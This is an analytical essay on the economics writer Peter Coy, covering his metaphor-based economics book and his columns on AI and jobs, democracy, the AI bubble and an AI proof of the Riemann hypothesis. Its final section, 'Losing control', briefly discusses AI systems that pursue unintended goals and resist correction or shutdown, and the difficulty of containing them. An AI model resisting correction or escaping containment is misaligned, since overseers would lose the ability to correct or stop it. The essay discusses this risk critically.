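Tatiana Utkina, of the Higher School of Economics in Russia, found in 2021 that people writing in English as a foreign language used more metaphors as they became more competent in their subject. That could easily be because they had learned the subject's vocabulary, much of which is metaphorical. Allan Harrison, an Australian education researcher, wrote in 2006 that students explore an analogy more deeply when they can connect it to their own experience. Gerard Steen of the University of Amsterdam described an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they read two short stories. Readers looked longer at deliberate metaphors, the kind a writer wants them to notice, than at ordinary ones, which is a sign of attention,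 or perhaps difficulty, but not of learning.

A 2019 thesis by Anqi Guo at Hong Kong Polytechnic University compared two groups of economics students in higher education. One group had lectures designed around deliberate metaphors, and a control group had traditional textbook teaching. The metaphor group did better on tests. Coy described the thesis without giving the number of students or their scores, so his audience couldn't tell how large the gain was or whether it might have been chance. The comparison is also flawed, because a carefully redesigned lecture may beat ordinary textbook teaching even if the metaphors add nothing. A fairer test would give the control group an equally careful lecture with plain examples.

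How a teacher presents a metaphor may also matter. *Metaphor Types as Strategies for Teaching Regression to Novice Learners* (2022) reports an experiment in which language and communication majors learned basic regression, a way of estimating how one quantity varies with another. The experiment compared metaphors that spell out systematic links with metaphors that rely on an overall resemblance. Coy uses both kinds. In his pressure cooker metaphor, the flame is demand and the steel pot is the limit on supply. He relies on overall resemblance when he borrows a German central banker's line that inflation is like toothpaste, hard to get back in the tube.

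### Economics Without Numbers

The book began in 2008, when the literary agent Jim Levine phoned Coy and said he should write a book on how the economy works. Coy thinks Levine had heard him on WNYC, whose listings show Coy on the air at least three times in the last six weeks of that year. Coy told How Much Can I Make? that he tried a couple of times to write the book straightforwardly, with definitions of terms like gross domestic product, but bored himself. He decided he needed a gimmick and chose metaphors.

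Coy expected to find 50 or 100 analogies and now has more than 500, many from other writers, countries and centuries. Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, used one to explain repo lending, in which a borrower hands over bonds as security for short-term cash. She compared it to a bowling alley, where you leave your own shoes at the desk to get a pair of theirs.

The book has no math, graphs or formulas. The French literary agency Eliane Benisti, in a notice from Coy's time at the Times, promised an illustration for each metaphor, a quick overview in large type for casual readers, a longer main text and a detailed index. The notice listed the subtitle as "A Guide for the Perplexed" and the publication date as winter 2027. The subtitle is now "An A-to-Z Guide for the Rest of Us," and W. W. Norton plans to publish the book on April 6, 2027, according to BulkBookstore, whose listing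 draws on the publisher's data from May 2026. The 500 entries would average a little over half a page each in a 272-page book, including the pictures.

Coy thinks students who begin without mathematics should go on to master the graphs, and he doesn't claim that anyone can learn all of economics this way. Before he started on BusinessWeek's economics staff, he bought a used textbook and practiced until he could redraw every graph in it.

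In the talk, he also said that the book "is written for the A.I. era," but didn't explain the phrase. He probably meant that intuition matters more when a machine can supply the answers, since he described the entries as a way to foster intuition and quoted Yavich's warning that overreliance on AI tools may weaken students' critical thinking. A reader who remembers the bathtub metaphor might notice when a chatbot confuses a country's debt, which is a stock, with its annual deficit, which is a flow. But Yavich was concerned that students would stop doing their own analysis, and reading 500 metaphors doesn't require them to do any.

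## What has Coy written about artificial intelligence?

When Coy writes about AI, he mostly asks whether machines will do people's jobs (substitution) or make people better at them (augmentation). He was BusinessWeek's technology editor in the 1990s, but his columns on this question start in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Robots and unions

The first, *A new book argues that unions can embrace technology that eliminates jobs*, was an interview with David Autor, an MIT economist who studies how technology and trade affect blue-collar workers. Coy began by observing that some people on the right love robots and hate unions, some on the left feel the opposite way, and Autor loves both. Autor expected automation to destroy some jobs, make the remaining workers more productive, raise incomes overall and create new kinds of work. He wanted unions to keep the wealthy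 from taking all the gains.

If a machine lets six people do the work of ten, the employer saves four wages, minus the cost of the machine. That money may go to the owners, to customers through lower prices, or to the six workers as raises. Workers who bargain together have a better chance of raises, but the unionized share of the private-sector workforce fell from 21 percent in 1979 to 6 percent in 2019. "Most people's fear of technology is really a fear of capitalism," Autor told Coy. He and his co-authors wanted a higher federal minimum wage and laws that made collective bargaining easier.

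The column doesn't mention that expensive labor makes machines more attractive. An employer will keep a worker who costs $30,000 a year if a machine that could do the job costs $33,000, but will buy the machine if the worker's pay rises to $35,000. Autor's policies could therefore speed up automation, although he thinks automation is useful and unavoidable.

For a second opinion, Coy called Steve Preston, the head of the charity Goodwill Industries International and a former member of George W. Bush's cabinet. Preston was more interested in helping people move to better-paid jobs than in unions or minimum wages. But he and Autor agreed that workers need training so they can use automation instead of losing their jobs to it. Coy didn't take a side, though he told Autor that the book's conclusions seemed liberal for an engineering school.

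### Asking the public

Coy was more willing to give his own opinion in *Can A.I. and Democracy Fix Each Other?*, published on April 5, 2023. Elon Musk and others had just called for a six-month moratorium on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Coy argued that the public, not "the tech bros," should decide what to do about AI. He added that AI could help democracy by finding points on which opponents agree and summarizing public opinion for officials.

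His main example was Polis, free software that Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, used to consult citizens. People post comments and respond to each other's, and an early form of AI groups the participants by opinion. In a hypothetical consultation, 60 participants like ride-hailing apps and 40 side with taxi drivers. Five of the 60 and 35 of the 40 might support a government ban on Uber, while 55 and 36 might agree that every driver must insure passengers. An ordinary debate would probably get stuck on the ban, but the software can identify the insurance rule as something both groups support. Participants in vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process, had reached a consensus on how to let Uber's standard service into the country.

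Divya Siddarth, a founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, told Coy that elites disagreed bitterly about AI but most of the public hadn't made up its mind, so there was still time to build a consensus. Beth Noveck of Northeastern University opposed the moratorium. Her lab had used AI tools to help people in Oakland, California, agree on building tiny houses for the homeless. Coy wasn't sure whether the moratorium was a good idea.

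All four people he interviewed were running projects of this kind, so nobody argued against them. Uber was also easier to regulate than AI. It needed permission to operate in Taiwan, and the government could enforce whatever its citizens agreed on, but the government has much less power over how a company in California trains its next model. Tang pointed out that Taiwan has several institutions widely regarded as impartial, which makes consensus easier to reach there than in the United States.

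### The 2024 newsletters

On January 24, 2024, Coy wrote about MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Autor leads with the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Coy later summed up the message as saying that people could design AI to empower workers rather than replace them. *Will A.I. Take All Our Jobs?* (2024), a notice from the initiative dated March 22, lists a Coy newsletter for which he interviewed Autor, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University. This may be the January newsletter, if MIT posted the notice late. It could also be a separate one, because the dates are two months apart and the full headline mentions only one economist.

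Autor had become more specific about AI by then. In an essay that February, Autor (2024) explained that pay depends on expertise that few people have. Most air traffic controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but not the other way round. He hoped that AI would let more people do work now reserved for experts. A nurse with good diagnostic software, for example, could handle cases that now wait for a doctor. The risk is that software will make some kinds of expertise unnecessary, so that anyone could do the job and the pay would fall.

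Coy's newsletter of April 5, 2024, covered a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a world in which nobody needs to work. He has since cited Bostrom for the idea that AI may one day be better than people at everything, including raising children.

Being worse than AI at everything wouldn't by itself put people out of work, for the same reason that a poor country can still trade with a rich one. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 legal briefs or 20 lesson plans, while a person needs a day to write one of either. The machine gives up five briefs for each lesson plan it writes, while the person gives up only one. As long as computing is scarce, it makes sense to leave the lesson plans to people. But a person's day of work is worth only three minutes of computing, so if computing is cheap, nobody could live on the wage.

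### Replace or empower?

Coy wrote most fully about artificial intelligence in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Us or Empower Us?*, published on January 13, 2025, less than four weeks before his newsletter ended. While in San Francisco for the economists' annual meeting, he had taken three rides in Waymo's driverless taxis. The rides were smooth, with gentle New Age music, and he found them haunting. He wrote that if AI replaced workers in one occupation after another, the unemployed might end up living on the charity of the billionaires and trillionaires who owned it.

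He took much of his argument from Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who was at the conference. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a computer's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human. Brynjolfsson thinks this led researchers to build machines that imitate people when they should have built machines that help them. Workers can bargain for a share of the gains as long as employers need them. Brynjolfsson calls the result the "Turing Trap" because workers lose that power once machines can replace them, and with it much of their ability to change the situation.

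Brynjolfsson asked why AI experts should imitate the human mind when Henry Ford hadn't tried to build a car that walked. But a machine can replace a worker without resembling one. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), the United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, and their job disappeared. The automatic exchanges that replaced them worked nothing like a person plugging in cables.

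Coy also cited Acemoglu and Restrepo's idea of "so-so technologies," which replace people without raising productivity much. His example was self-checkout in supermarkets. If a machine does $100 worth of a cashier's work for $95, the cashier loses $100 in wages but the store saves only $5. Even if the store passes all of that on to shoppers, they have little extra to spend on things that other people make. If the machine costs $20, the store saves $80, and lower prices or higher profits can pay for much more new work elsewhere. A mediocre replacement can therefore be worse for workers as a group than an excellent one, though the cashier loses the job in both cases.

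This complicates the choice in Coy's headline, because substitution can still benefit workers if the savings are large enough. Driverless taxis could be either kind of technology.

Coy's own view was optimistic. He wrote that empowering workers was "the historical norm," and that most technologies had either made people more effective, like mechanized looms, or created new products, like nylon. The loom is an odd choice because, although it made each factory weaver far more productive, it also caused the earnings of Britain's handloom weavers to collapse in the early nineteenth century.

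The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have used that kind of case to object to Brynjolfsson. They argue that automating one person's task can augment another person's work. London's taxi drivers had an advantage because they had spent years memorizing the streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which hurt them but allowed many other people to drive passengers for a living. An engineer who set out to avoid automating human skills would not have built satellite navigation. On this view, a technology should be judged by who loses a task, who gains from it and how many there are of each, and the designer's intentions are a poor guide to that.

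The objection is a good argument against judging a technology by whether it copies something people do. It is weaker against Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power, because a driverless taxi replaces both the London cabbie and the newcomer with a satnav.

### Who pays for the training?

Coy wrote that people will need a lot more education to benefit from AI. He quoted an estimate from a 2022 essay by Brynjolfsson that for every dollar companies spend on machine learning, they may need to spend nine on "intangible human capital," roughly what their people know and can do.

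For a company with 300 employees that buys $200,000 of machine learning software, this would mean another $1.8 million. The software would be a tenth of the total cost. If all $1.8 million went into training, it would come to $6,000 per employee.

If the training lets each employee produce $3,000 more a year, the company gets its money back in two years, provided everybody stays at the same pay. But a competitor that has spent nothing on training can offer a trained employee a $2,500 raise and still gain $500 a year. If the first company matches the offer, it needs 12 years to recover the $6,000. Coy writes that employers may not pay for training because they fear losing trained staff, and that workers may not be able to afford it themselves. Brynjolfsson concluded that governments should provide the training or give companies an incentive to do so.

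That is reasonable in theory, but a subsidy also goes to companies that would have trained their staff anyway, and Coy's 2022 trade column had described a federal program for displaced workers that approved no requests in its first seven years. The estimate is tentative ("may need") and predates ChatGPT, which people can use without much instruction.

If the estimate is roughly right, the benefits of AI will take time to appear. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have called this the productivity J-curve. A company that is retraining its staff and reorganizing their work spends money and time without having more to sell, so its measured productivity falls before it rises. As a young reporter in Rochester, Coy had puzzled over a different J-curve, in trade.

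### What has happened to jobs since

The clearest sign of substitution so far is among young workers. Stanford economists found in payroll data that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to AI had dropped by 16 percent in just over a year, according to Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026). Brynjolfsson and two colleagues had reported a similar decline in August 2025. In that study, young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks but not in those where it mostly assists people, as Coy's distinction would predict.

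However, Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market," as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring people about its product, but McCrory was contradicting its chief executive, who had warned of heavy white-collar job losses.

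Both findings can be true. If a field has 1,000 workers and 100 of them are 25 or younger, a 16 percent drop in that group is 16 jobs, or 1.6 percent of the field. That could easily go unnoticed in national figures that also cover nurses, roofers and cooks. It would still matter a lot to new graduates, and perhaps later to everyone else if companies stop training the people who would have become senior staff.

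Economists have become more worried since Coy's column. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July 2026 about how unprepared the world is for AI's effects, and that one of its organizers compared the situation to driving in fog. Brynjolfsson helped organize the statement, and Acemoglu, long a skeptic about how much AI would change, signed it, as the technology newsletter Platformer noted. But half of the 16 leading economists The Wall Street Journal surveyed a month earlier expected no net change in the number of jobs.

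### The bubble

Coy was more cheerful about AI in *Who Cares If AI Is a Bubble?*, which The Free Press published on October 15, 2025. He argued that a boom can be bad for investors and still good for the public. A century ago, the United States had more than 100 carmakers. Most lost their investors' money, but a powerful industry emerged. The dot-com bubble destroyed Pets.com but left behind Amazon. Coy wrote that the AI bubble will have been worth it if AI is as important as people think.

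He supported this by quoting Robert Atkinson, the president of the think tank ITIF, who said that society's return on new technologies is usually two or three times what investors earn. That ratio doesn't help much in judging a bubble, in which many investors lose money, because multiplying a loss by two or three doesn't produce a public benefit. An average for new technologies also can't show whether the last hundred billion dollars of a boom was well spent.

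Coy had covered the housing bust, which hurt millions of people who had never speculated on a house, because borrowed money had paid for the boom and the losses spread through the banks. Whether an AI crash would hurt only investors depends a lot on how much of the spending is funded by debt. AI chips also go out of date within years, while a railroad or a fiber-optic cable can outlast the company that built it by decades.

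Atkinson also told Coy it was "ridiculous" to think that a few "gazillionaires" would dominate AI. Nine months earlier, Coy had imagined the unemployed living on the charity of trillionaires. The two articles are easier to reconcile if the public means consumers, who can benefit from cheap AI whoever owns it, but the public also includes people who lose their jobs to AI. A month later, the economist Tyler Cowen took a different line in the same outlet, writing in *Is AI a Bubble?* (2025) that it was too early to call AI valuations a bubble.

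### The Riemann hypothesis

In late November 2026, Coy published a post called "How to Cope with Our Inferiority" in Economics for Everyone. According to Reletter's listing, it begins with an "enchanting book" he had read years before, Dan Rockmore's *Stalking the Riemann Hypothesis*. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, implies that prime numbers stay very close to a predictable average as they thin out. For instance, there are 25 primes below 100 but only 168 below 1,000. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than a century and a half.

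AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis days before Coy's post appeared. The writer Erik Hoel published an essay about the proof, *On the day the Riemann hypothesis fell to AI* (2026), on November 21. The timing suggests that the inferiority in Coy's title refers to humans' inferiority to machines. In January 2025, Coy was still writing about AI outdoing people at everything as a future possibility.

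### Losing control

Coy has written much less about people losing control of AI, where a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend and they can't correct it or shut it down. He came closest in the 2023 democracy column, where he used two metaphors.

Coy used the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then embraced his daughter, to explain that AI may give you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. Researchers worry about this, and it resembles Delhi's bounty on cobras. But in the myth Midas begs to have his wish undone, and it is. An AI system that resists correction is a harder problem. Citizens' assemblies might help people make better wishes, but they wouldn't help correct such a system.

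The other metaphor came from Colin Megill, whose nonprofit built Polis. Speaking about using large language models in Polis, he said, "We're in zoo construction, but we haven't ordered the lions." Coy applied this to AI in general. He wrote that you can avoid getting eaten by having no lions, but it is much better to have lions that can't get out of their cages. That assumes somebody knows how to contain AI, which, unlike a lion, gets stronger every year. Supporters of a moratorium wanted one partly because they thought nobody knew how yet.

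His choice of books is further evidence of this. Bostrom is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), about how hard it would be to control a machine much smarter than people. In the book Coy covered in 2024, Bostrom mostly assumes that things have gone well and asks what people would do with their lives. When Coy wrote in January 2025 that humanity had no reason to race toward a "dystopian outcome," he meant AI that is better than us at everything. He didn't discuss whether it would do what we told it.
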